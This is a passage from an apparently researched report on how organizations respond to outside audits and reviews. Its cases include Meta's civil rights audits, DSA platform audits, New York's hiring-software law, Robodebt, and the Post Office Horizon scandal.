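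The zero for advertising is less informative because several of those items involved ongoing work with no end point, such as regular meetings with civil rights groups. The high figure for elections also needs some caution, because the 2020 election gave the company a fixed deadline and some of the measures it counted as implemented were no longer active by the time of the report.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, praised Meta for examining its own practices. But its *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) called for "more meaningful and substantial work".

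By March 2023, 97 of the 117 items were either implemented or "ongoing work", according to Roy Austin, whom Meta had hired to lead its new civil rights team (Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*). Another 11 were in progress, three were under evaluation and six were declined, three times as many as in 2021. The rise from 65 to 97 partly reflects a change of categories, because in 2021 Meta had counted ongoing work separately from implemented items.

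Austin also described a new system for showing housing ads to a fairer mix of people. This was a real change to an algorithm, but Meta built it with the Justice Department, which had sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. The lawsuit probably explains more of this change than the audit does.

Some of the audit's results didn't last. Bloomberg's *Meta Retreats From Diversity and Inclusion, Appeasing Trump* (2025) reported that in January 2025 Meta stopped requiring managers to interview candidates from underrepresented groups and ended its efforts to use diverse suppliers. Meta had listed the interview rule as implemented in 2021. The same week, Meta loosened its hate speech rules and Austin announced his departure, according to Axios (2025). The weaving plants near Mumbai often lost practices when a manager left, but Meta's leaders ended these changes deliberately, even though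 the company had hired experts to carry out the audit's recommendations.

### The review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine

The second audit examined how Meta moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned it from the consultancy BSR after Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination. *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022) reports that BSR found no intentional bias, but found that Meta's policies had unintentionally restricted the speech of Palestinians and Arabs and that Meta had left up some posts inciting violence against Israelis and Jews.

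BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta (2022) published a response to each. The table shows what happened to the recommendations up to June 2025, the date the last update covers (Meta, 2025).

| Meta's answer in 2022 | Recommendations | Reported complete by 2025 | Still in progress | Dropped or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will implement | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Will implement in part | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
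| Assessing feasibility | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| No further action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta's first answers to the recommendations predicted the outcomes fairly well. Meta reported completing four of the six recommendations it had first answered with "assessing feasibility", which suggests that this answer was not just a polite refusal.

In its final update, Meta describes all 16 completed recommendations as "fully implemented", an uptake of 76 percent. This overstates Meta's uptake, because its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and it had promised to carry out three of the 16 only in part. Meta was already doing four others, or had done them by the time it first replied to BSR, and earlier updates listed those four separately (Meta, 2023). Without them, Meta completed 12 of the 21 recommendations, or 57 percent, after its first reply.

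Meta could complete several recommendations without changing much, because they required only a review or assessment. For instance, BSR recommended that Meta review whether it needed new rules on posts that glorify violence. Meta did the review, changed its rules on gender-based violence and decided its existing policies mostly covered the rest (Meta, 2024).

Meta also made more substantial changes. It narrowed its ban on praising dangerous organizations to allow more political discussion. In November 2024, more than a year into the war that began in October 2023, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta had said this required a fundamental change to its systems, which may explain why it took over two years.

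Three of the five recommendations that Meta dropped, refused or hasn't finished would have given users or the public more information about its moderation. They concerned fuller explanations to users it penalizes, its internal guidance for moderators, and the number of posts that governments ask it to remove. A fourth was to measure how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Meta agreed in 2022 that this would be worthwhile but abandoned the work in 2025, citing limited resources and other priorities. These gaps will make it harder for outsiders to check whether the completed changes worked.

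In October 2024, a group of civil society organizations wrote to Meta that its response to BSR's report was insufficient and that Meta still removed too many posts about Palestine (the letter is included in Article 19's *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). Meta's updates don't settle the dispute, because they describe its actions without giving error rates before and after. Meta also doesn't claim that BSR caused the changes, and a footnote describes its actions only as steps that "may correlate to points BSR raised".

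### Companies that rent their AI

Microsoft and Meta own the systems that outsiders criticized, but most deployers build on another company's model. Many deployers pay for penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into their applications. Cobalt, which sells these tests, publishes figures on how many of the flaws its customers fix.

Cobalt (2025) reported that customers had fixed 69 percent of serious flaws across all types of tests, but only 21 percent of those in applications built on language models. In 2026 the figure for AI applications was 38 percent, still the lowest of any type, according to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. Testers also rated 32 percent of their findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12 percent across all tests.

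It is hard to tell how much deployers improved between the two reports. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the same 21 percent for flaws in generative AI applications generally, so it's unclear whether the figure covers all flaws or only serious ones. According to the 2026 announcement, the typical organization fixes 86 percent of its high-risk flaws in all software. A few customers with hundreds of unrepaired flaws could make the share fixed across all customers much lower, so the 69 and 21 percent from 2025 are the better comparison.

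Cobalt benefits when companies worry about unrepaired flaws. A separate research firm, the Cyentia Institute, analyzed the 2026 data, which gives some protection against exaggeration. But Cobalt supplied that data, so Cyentia's analysis can't show whether Cobalt's 2,700 customers resemble other companies. Companies that pay for security tests probably take security more seriously than most, in which case the average deployer fixes even less.

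Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate mainly to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't repair. The 2025 figures allow a rough check. If customers fixed 69 percent of the serious flaws in their own code, as they did across all tests, and none of those in the model, about 70 percent of the serious flaws would have to be in the model to produce the overall rate of 21 percent. That share is plausible for applications that are little more than a model and a chat window, but less so for complicated ones, where the deployer writes much of the code around the model.

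A deployer can respond to a flaw in a rented model by restricting which data the model can reach, as Ollmann recommends, or by changing suppliers. These are decision changes, and they may remove a feature that the deployer's customers want.

### What happens to the results inside a deployer

Cobalt also commissioned a survey of about 450 security professionals. Among senior executives, 57 percent believed their organization consistently met its deadlines for repairing flaws, but only 15 percent of the staff who do the repairs agreed. The two groups may have worked at different companies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many executives don't know what happens to the reports they pay for. A researcher who interviewed only executives would probably overestimate how often organizations act on findings.

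In one survey, one in five respondents reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year, and another 18 percent were unsure whether they had had one. In the same survey, 86 percent of organizations used vendors' tools without proof of security testing (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*).

Poor records make it harder to act on a finding, because a deployer may struggle to work out which of its products the finding affects or who should respond. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, reviewed earlier research and found that AI teams often treat documentation as optional because they are busy with several projects at once.

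Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) claims the organizations that fix critical AI flaws fastest have better structure rather than bigger budgets. Its evidence is that companies with continuous testing programs were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical flaws within three days as those that tested only occasionally or to satisfy a rule. Cobalt sells such programs, and companies that are already well organized may be more likely to buy them.

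None of this research tracks what happens to a red team's report at a company with few AI specialists. Researchers would learn much more from interviewing the people who received the report, and interviewing them again six months later, than from surveying opinions about deadlines.

### Publicity, expertise and control of the model

Control of the model probably explains much of the gap between developers and deployers. Microsoft could retrain its software after Gender Shades, but a company that rented the software had to wait for Microsoft to do it. This explanation is uncertain because the evidence on deployers comes mostly from one company that sells tests. Deployers also tend to have less AI expertise than developers, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of not controlling the model.

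Among companies that control their models, publicity seems to explain reductions in errors better than expertise does. Amazon had far more resources than Kairos and presumably at least as much expertise as Megvii, yet its product made the most errors in 2018. Amazon released a new version after researchers published those results. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii also had the expertise to reduce their products' errors before the audit, although they may not have looked for them.

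Publicity alone does not ensure that a company acts on an audit, since Meta's two audits were also public. Gender Shades reported an error rate that outsiders could measure again, and ranked each company against its competitors. Meta decided when a recommendation was complete, and its audits did not compare it with competitors. The responses may also have differed because retraining a classifier is simpler than changing how thousands of employees moderate posts.

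Researchers could test whether deployers leave flaws unrepaired because they lack expertise or because they lack control over the model. If companies repair flaws in their own code at the usual rate but leave those in the model, lack of control is the main obstacle. If they leave both, they probably lack expertise or time. Researchers could also compare companies that rent closed models with similar companies that run models with downloadable weights, which they can retrain. If both groups leave the same share of flaws unrepaired, being able to change the model makes little difference to companies that don't know how to do it.

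## Audits required by law on European platforms and New York employers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires Meta and other owners of very large online platforms to pay for an audit every year and reply publicly to the auditor's recommendations. These audits cover different subjects from the audits of Meta's civil rights and human rights records, which no law required Meta to answer. New York City requires employers to audit the software they use for hiring, but doesn't require them to act on the results.

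### How the European audits work

The DSA covers the AI systems that platforms use to recommend posts, target ads and detect illegal content, along with much else. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. Article 37 of the law sets out a yearly procedure:

1. The platform hires an independent auditor, pays for the audit, and gives the auditor access to its data and premises. As Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains, the auditor needs technical expertise, must have no conflict of interest, and can't work for the same platform indefinitely.
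2. The auditor gives an opinion on each legal obligation, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion on the service negative.
3. Where an opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor normally recommends what the platform should change and by when.
4. The platform publishes a reply stating what it has done or will do about each recommendation. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measure.

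The platform has to respond to the auditor but doesn't have to agree. Separately, the Commission can investigate a platform and fine its owner up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

### Google's second audit

The accounting firm EY audited Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping for the year to May 2025. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the audit covered 352 obligations across the five services, and EY gave a negative opinion on 21 of them. Google says it has fixed 18 of the 21, or 86 percent.

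| Negative findings | Number | Google's account | Did EY check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from the first audit | 9 | Fixed during the second audit | Yes |
| Others fixed early | 2 | Fixed during the second audit | Yes |
| Appeal information and priority notices | 7 | Fixed afterwards | No |
| Summaries and translations of policies | 3 | Not finished | No |

The nine older findings are the best evidence here that an audit led to changes. EY reported them in 2024, Google fixed them, and EY then checked the fixes. EY still had to give negative opinions because Google had broken the rules for part of the year. Google might have fixed some of the nine without an audit, but the sequence from finding to fix is much clearer than in most of the AI developers' cases.

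The seven later fixes are less certain. Google doesn't list them, but only two groups of findings fit its description. Three findings were about messages that didn't tell people how to appeal after Google rejected their report of illegal content. The other four were about slow responses to "trusted flaggers", organizations whose reports platforms must handle first. For three of those four, Google had repaired the fault behind one delayed report but still planned to review its whole process. For the fourth, YouTube had changed its process in March 2025, and EY had not tested the change.

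Many of the faults were small. YouTube, for example, had not published 23 of its policies in two of the EU's 24 official languages. EY gave a negative opinion if it found an error rate above 5 percent, and 2 of the 30 messages it sampled lacked appeal information. Even if the true error rate were 3 percent, which is within the limit, EY would by chance find at least two errors in 30 messages about 23 percent of the time.

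EY also made seven recommendations about how Google assesses and reduces "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. All seven concerned documentation, wording, templates or deadline tracking. Google had carried out four, one by restoring wording it had used in 2023.

Some of Google's answers commit it to very little. EY suggested that YouTube let people without a YouTube channel report illegal content through its normal menu. YouTube replied that it was considering this and deciding how far a change was "necessary and appropriate", since those people could already use a web form. The web form may be a good reason not to change the menu, but readers can't tell whether YouTube has accepted or refused the recommendation.

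### X's refusals

FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, for the year to August 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform managed systemic risks. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) has 37 items, and in at least 12 of them X declined to do what FTI recommended.

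FTI wanted X's risk assessment to cover each of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts people see, and "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting how far they spread. X refused, saying it would wait for the Commission's decision because the Commission was already investigating its compliance with this part of the law, the law's meaning was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with that decision. X wrote "Not applicable" under alternative measures. It gave the same reasons for four other refusals.

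Albert calls this a weak excuse. The Commission could have interpreted the law differently, but it is hard to see how a more thorough risk assessment would have conflicted with its decision.

X had a better argument against FTI's advice to check users' ages more strictly. It pointed out that the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, and that the Commission was still preparing guidelines. Those guidelines came out in July 2025 and are not binding. Compact reports that they no longer treat users' own statements of their age as sufficient, which supports FTI's main criticism.

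X agreed to fix several faults in its transparency reports, mostly by publishing more figures. It refused the recommendations that would have required it to verify ages or study the effects of its algorithms. X's staff answered FTI in enough legal detail to show that they understood what it wanted, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the refusals.

For the second audit, X replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold their opinion on many obligations that the Commission is investigating, partly because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. BDO withheld its opinion on ten obligations, including the main ones on systemic risk. It gave no negative opinions on the rest and made no recommendations, so X had none to accept or refuse in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

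Of the other platforms in the first round, only AliExpress also changed auditors, though the law allows such changes and X may have had other reasons for its own. Like the factories in Gujarat, X chose and paid its auditor. X would appear to have improved if judged by the number of recommendations it refused, which fell from at least 12 to none.

Withheld opinions can also make a platform's results look better. In its account of the first round, Meta said that EY's audit had found it fully compliant on over 90 percent of the 54 provisions that received a conclusion. EY reached no conclusion on another 14 because of Commission investigations. Including those 14 lowers the fully compliant share to roughly 72 percent. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip obligations under investigation, and argues that audits matter most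 for those obligations.

### The trend across platforms

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 services in the first audit round and 23 in the second.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
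| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The last row hardly changed because a negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Google's services have about 70 obligations each. If each obligation had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative opinion, about 99 percent of services would fail overall. With a 1 percent chance, about half would still fail. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether platforms are responding to their audits.

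The fall from 11 to 6 percent is more informative, but the two rounds don't cover the same services, and the percentages leave out opinions that auditors withheld. X's change of auditor can't explain much of the fall. If the other services have about as many obligations as Google's, the first round produced nearly 150 negative opinions, and X received only a small share of them.

The improvement was also uneven. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round, whereas up to 25 percent of their opinions on some of those obligations were negative in the first. But the share of negative opinions rose from 15 to 43 percent on the duty to notify people promptly about decisions on their reports and tell them how to appeal, and from zero to 23 percent on handling trusted flaggers' reports. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to how they moderate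 content, with little evidence yet of whether the corrections last.

KPMG sells these audits and has TikTok as a client, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Academic researchers are more critical. Zornetta, who analyzed all 19 first-round audits, found large differences in how platforms carried out the same transparency duties. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. KPMG's percentages may be accurate, but fewer negative opinions don't necessarily mean fewer faults if auditors don't test much.

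The published analyses cover only the first two rounds of reports, and the third is due in late 2026. Auditors must now also check commitments on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data, and they may use the guidelines on protecting minors as a standard. Negative opinions could therefore become more common even if the platforms improve. A fair comparison would track the same obligations at the same services through all three rounds.

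### Who decides what counts as compliance

The main criticism of the audits is that platforms help define the standards they have to meet. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but doesn't give a number. Facebook defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this very lenient. EY had agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called a Facebook definition inadequate. BDO's audit report, published by X (2025), likewise leaves interpretations and benchmarks to the platform.

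Auditors can pass platforms that are doing different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let influencers label paid content. The auditors judged all eight compliant, although they seemed to understand the duty differently and some checked compliance more rigorously than others.

Critics also object that the recommendations favor documentation over reducing harm. A platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Albert found that at least three first-round auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, instead of naming a feature that the platform should have assessed. A platform can easily carry out such a recommendation, but doing so may not prevent any harmful launches.

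Checking documents can also miss what an algorithm does. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34 percent of the videos shown to accounts that had never posted a comment, the explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test products directly, as the Gender Shades researchers did, by simulating users and recording how the algorithm responds.

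The auditors have a reasonable defense. The law leaves many of its terms open, and the Commission's rules for the audits refer to the platforms' own benchmarks. If every auditor invented a standard, the results would be even harder to compare. Publishing the benchmarks is also useful, because outsiders could not otherwise have criticized Facebook's seven violations. Even the recommendations about documents can be useful. EY asked Google to record enough detail for an auditor to repeat its risk ratings, and without that detail nobody outside Google can properly challenge the ratings.

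This defense is strongest for the first round of audits, when everyone was new to the law and it made sense to start with documentation. But a year later, EY's recommendations on Google's risk assessments were still all about documentation. If the third round is the same, it will be hard to argue that better documents are leading to anything else.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less of employers. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year since July 2023 to test the tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tools.

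The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish that number and keep using the tool unchanged. Separate laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it.

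Few New York employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6 percent of employers) and 13 notices (3.3 percent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion in deciding whether it covers their tool. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to post an audit, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Still, even if the law covered only a quarter of the 391 employers, fewer than one in five of those would have posted an audit.

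SHRM's *New York City AI Law* quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless". According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers can't be expected to find or use the published audits. Since the study, state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law, and the city has promised improvements, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports.

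By contrast, 23 of the 25 services required to publish a European audit in 2025 had done so by December. The Commission names the services the rules cover, so a missing report is obvious. It also has only about two dozen services to monitor, while New York has a great many employers. The duty to reply therefore probably explains little of the difference in publication.

The DSA also requires each platform to have a compliance team with a qualified and independent head. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, this should help platforms learn from repeated audits. KPMG reports that these teams understood the DSA much better by the second year. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to have staff who can interpret a bias audit.

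### What a written answer adds

A published reply puts a company's reasons on record, so readers can check them against later events. In 2024, FTI told X that the platform's public archive of ads was too hard for ordinary people to search, and recommended letting them search several countries at once. X refused and said it would wait for the Commission. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. X then promised better search features, faster responses and more information about ads, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

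X had to answer FTI in writing, and its public reply shows that it knew about the problem in 2024 and chose to wait. It committed to changing the archive only after the fine. FTI, the harshest auditor of the first round, had judged X broadly compliant on this point and so was still more lenient than the regulator.

A duty to answer also doesn't ensure that the answer is true. BDO states in its audit report that it gives no assurance on X's reply. The next auditor can check whether the platform kept its promises, as EY did for nine findings about Google, but the platform chooses that auditor. And the platform has to answer only the auditor's recommendations, so it can avoid a difficult question that the auditor doesn't raise.

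The Commission has gone further with X's promised changes. An independent auditor will check them, and X must fully carry out any recommendations. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan "overall inadequate" and objected to the audit arrangements, among other things, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to make the changes before the audit. A duty to act on recommendations should produce more change than a duty to reply to them, but it could also make an auditor more cautious about what to recommend, especially if X chooses the auditor.

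## Inquiries into outside reports that were ignored or acted on

X's written replies show only what the company was willing to say in public. An official inquiry can force an organization to hand over emails and drafts, and can question the people who read a report. Britain's Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), for example, heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and disclosed 274,604 documents to the parties.

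Governments usually order inquiries after disasters, so inquiries can't show how often organizations ignore outside reports. Suppose 100 agencies shelve a critical report and 100 others act on one. If ten of the agencies that shelved a report later have a disaster, but only one of those that acted does, there will be 11 inquiries. Ten of them (91 percent) will involve an agency that shelved a report, although only half of all the agencies did. Inquiries are much more useful for learning why an organization didn't act.

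The best-documented cases involve ordinary software or simple automation rather than modern AI. The British Post Office used an accounting system, an Australian welfare department divided yearly incomes by 26, and a Dutch agency scored students with a few fixed rules. A fourth case concerns Facebook's privacy procedures.

### PwC's review of Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from Australians on welfare. The Department of Human Services averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. People who couldn't disprove a discrepancy had to repay money.

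The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the scheme's method of averaging people's income across fortnights was inaccurate and broke social security law. Suppose a cleaner earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion following several class actions, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

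After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. Kathryn Campbell, its most senior official, phoned the consultancy PwC to ask for an outside review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, reconstructs what happened next from emails and testimony.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
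|---|---|
| February 8 | At an official's request, PwC removes references to debt from its proposal. |
| February 14 | PwC signs a contract worth A$853,859 before tax, which requires a report at the end. |
| April 17 | Deputy secretary Malisa Golightly asks PwC to add a statement to its slides that using an online system is still the right approach, if PwC believes it. PwC agrees 13 minutes later. |
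| May 4 | PwC gives a manager at the department a printed draft of the report. |
| May 22 | PwC presents its slides to the minister. |
| May 30 | PwC staff circulate a 106-page version of the report among themselves. |
| June 5 | The department asks PwC for its final invoice, although it has not received the final report. |

The department did not ask PwC to check whether averaging produced correct debts. PwC's proposal included a question about the legal basis of the department's rules, but none of the seven main conclusions in the late draft concerned legality. PwC thought the scheme's overall intent was sound and its implementation needed a redesign. The department could have followed all of PwC's advice and still run an unlawful scheme.

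PwC's team worked in the department's offices, close to Malisa Golightly, who supervised the review and repeatedly asked for changes to the slides. In April one PwC partner, Shane West, questioned how far the team was "selling the message of Malisa in particular versus presenting our analysis and views". Working inside a client's offices makes it easier for the client to influence the findings. PwC also had a commercial reason to be agreeable, since the department gave it a second contract in late May to help with implementation.

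### Why the department never received the final report

PwC completed the report but didn't deliver it, and neither side has a written record of the reason. The department still paid the full fee. Questioning West at a hearing, Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes suggested that the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink" to bury the report, according to InDaily (2023).

The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell told another PwC partner, Terry Weber, on or about June 6 that the department didn't want the report finished (quoted in Crikey, 2023). It inferred that she wanted to protect the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission took further evidence and decided that Golightly had more likely given the instruction, without Campbell's involvement. That conclusion relies partly on Campbell's sworn denial. Golightly had died before the Royal Commission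 began, so she could not give her side.

Both bodies thought the motive was to avoid embarrassment. According to the later investigation, the department feared that someone would leak the report or obtain it under freedom of information law. The slides were safer because attaching them to a Cabinet submission made them confidential.

The two bodies disagree about how much the minister missed. The Royal Commission considered the report far more critical than the slides, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission considered the two equally damning. The main witness for the second view was Jason McNamara, the manager who had received the printed draft. He may have had an interest in playing down the difference.

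Bill Shorten, a later minister and a political opponent of the scheme, said the draft put the error rate at 27 percent or more. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, he called the undelivered report a missed opportunity to stop Robodebt five years earlier. That claim is probably too strong if the minister at the time had already seen the main conclusions, especially since PwC recommended repairing the scheme rather than ending it. Publishing the report might have done more than delivering it, because a public error rate would have helped people challenge their debts.

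The obstacle here was the department's unwillingness. The best evidence is McNamara's testimony in *Operation Myrtleford* that fear of leaks was a "genuine issue". The department understood PwC's work well enough to edit it closely and to hire the firm again. It seems to have accepted the advice but refused a document that outsiders might read. In August 2017 it resumed income averaging. The New Daily (2024) reported that Australia's Public Service Commissioner later found that Campbell had caused the resumption when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate.

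### Other outside warnings about Robodebt

Golightly had also avoided an outside legal opinion. In January 2017 the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, recommended a legal review of the whole process if the department wanted assurance. Golightly was reluctant to "scare the horses" by asking outside lawyers, and the department didn't commission the review. The government got an opinion from the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, in September 2019, while defending a court case over the debts. By November it had stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. An opinion in early 2017 might have ended the practice more than two years sooner.

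In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, wrongly concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Ombudsman could compel evidence but still depended on officials to be honest about what they had.

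A year later Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a member of an appeals tribunal, published a paper arguing that the debts were illegal. The department told reporters it "strongly refutes" such claims. Its new secretary, Renee Leon, asked Musolino whether they could be confident in the scheme's legal basis, and Musolino said yes. Musolino later testified that she had believed this, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that she had acted corruptly. Her answer to Leon therefore looks more like an expert's mistake than a refusal to listen. The department had plenty of lawyers, but it needed one who was willing to reconsider a position it had defended for years.

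The Royal Commission proposed standards for documenting important decisions. It also proposed that the government stop keeping documents secret just because they are labeled "Cabinet document." These proposals are more relevant to PwC's report than its proposal that departments finalize any draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. That rule wouldn't have applied to the report, because PwC was not giving legal advice.

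### Second Sight and Deloitte at the Post Office

Horizon is accounting software that the technology company Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When it showed a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Post Office prosecutions led to about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015.

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine the system. Their interim report of July 2013 said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it also described two software defects that had affected 76 branches. In public, the Post Office emphasized the first finding.

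The Post Office's lawyers saw the importance of the defects within a week. On July 15 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm that handled its prosecutions, advised that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell the courts about defects he knew of. Jenkins had been an expert witness for the prosecution, and Clarke wrote that the Post Office should not use him as one again.

The Post Office stopped using Jenkins and soon almost stopped prosecuting subpostmasters. Its lawyers also reviewed earlier cases, but only as far back as 2010. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of Clarke's advice until their appeals in 2020. The Post Office therefore acted on Second Sight's work in future prosecutions, where it had little to lose. Reopening old convictions would have meant far more compensation and damage to its reputation.

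Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015. The accountants' last report concluded that Horizon was not fit for purpose in some cases, but the Post Office rejected that conclusion.

In 2014, the Post Office asked the consultancy Deloitte to review the documents that supported its confidence in Horizon. Deloitte did not test the system itself, but it reported that Fujitsu staff with special access could add transactions to a branch's accounts and could in theory alter stored records. This mattered in court because prosecutors often assumed that only the subpostmaster and branch staff could have changed the figures. In August 2015, the Post Office still told the BBC that nobody could edit transactions recorded by branches. The statement may have been carefully worded, since adding a transaction is not quite the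 same as editing one, but it would have misled most people who heard it.

The Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, commissioned another review from the barrister Jonathan Swift, who recommended in early 2016 that Deloitte investigate remote access further. Parker told the inquiry that he did not give his board the full review because of legal advice about keeping it confidential. After subpostmasters sued that year, the company moved the remaining work under its litigation lawyers, which helped keep the results from the subpostmasters. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

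Unwillingness explains the response to Second Sight. Clarke's advice shows that people acting for the Post Office understood the finding and knew what it meant for the courts. The case of Deloitte's report is less clear. Some executives testified that they hadn't grasped the importance of remote access, so the difficulty of putting technical findings into terms executives understood may have played a part at first. That explanation is much weaker for the period after Swift set out the issue for the chairman in a lawyer's language.

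The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not settled who was responsible. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation, though the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote that some employees knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The rest of the report will explain "who knew what and when", according to the inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest could not appear before September. The police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

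### Facebook's favorable privacy assessments

The Post Office and the Australian department both had critical findings that they could have acted on, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a favorable report. In 2012 the FTC settled a complaint that Facebook misled users about their privacy. The resulting order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the work.

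PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". During that period, in December 2015, the Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook then asked the company to delete the data but did not tell the affected users, whose number Facebook later put at up to 87 million.

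The published version of the assessment has large redactions, so it's unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the incident. PwC may also have interpreted its task narrowly, as checking that Facebook followed its stated procedures. Those procedures could all have worked as described while an outside app developer passed on data it had already collected.

PwC's assessment contained no adverse finding for the FTC to understand, translate or resist, so the usual obstacles don't explain why the FTC failed to act on it. The FTC could have asked why PwC was satisfied with Facebook's controls after the Guardian's story, but the favorable conclusion gave it little reason to. It announced an investigation only in March 2018, after the New York Times and the Observer, the Guardian's sister paper, had published far more about the affair.

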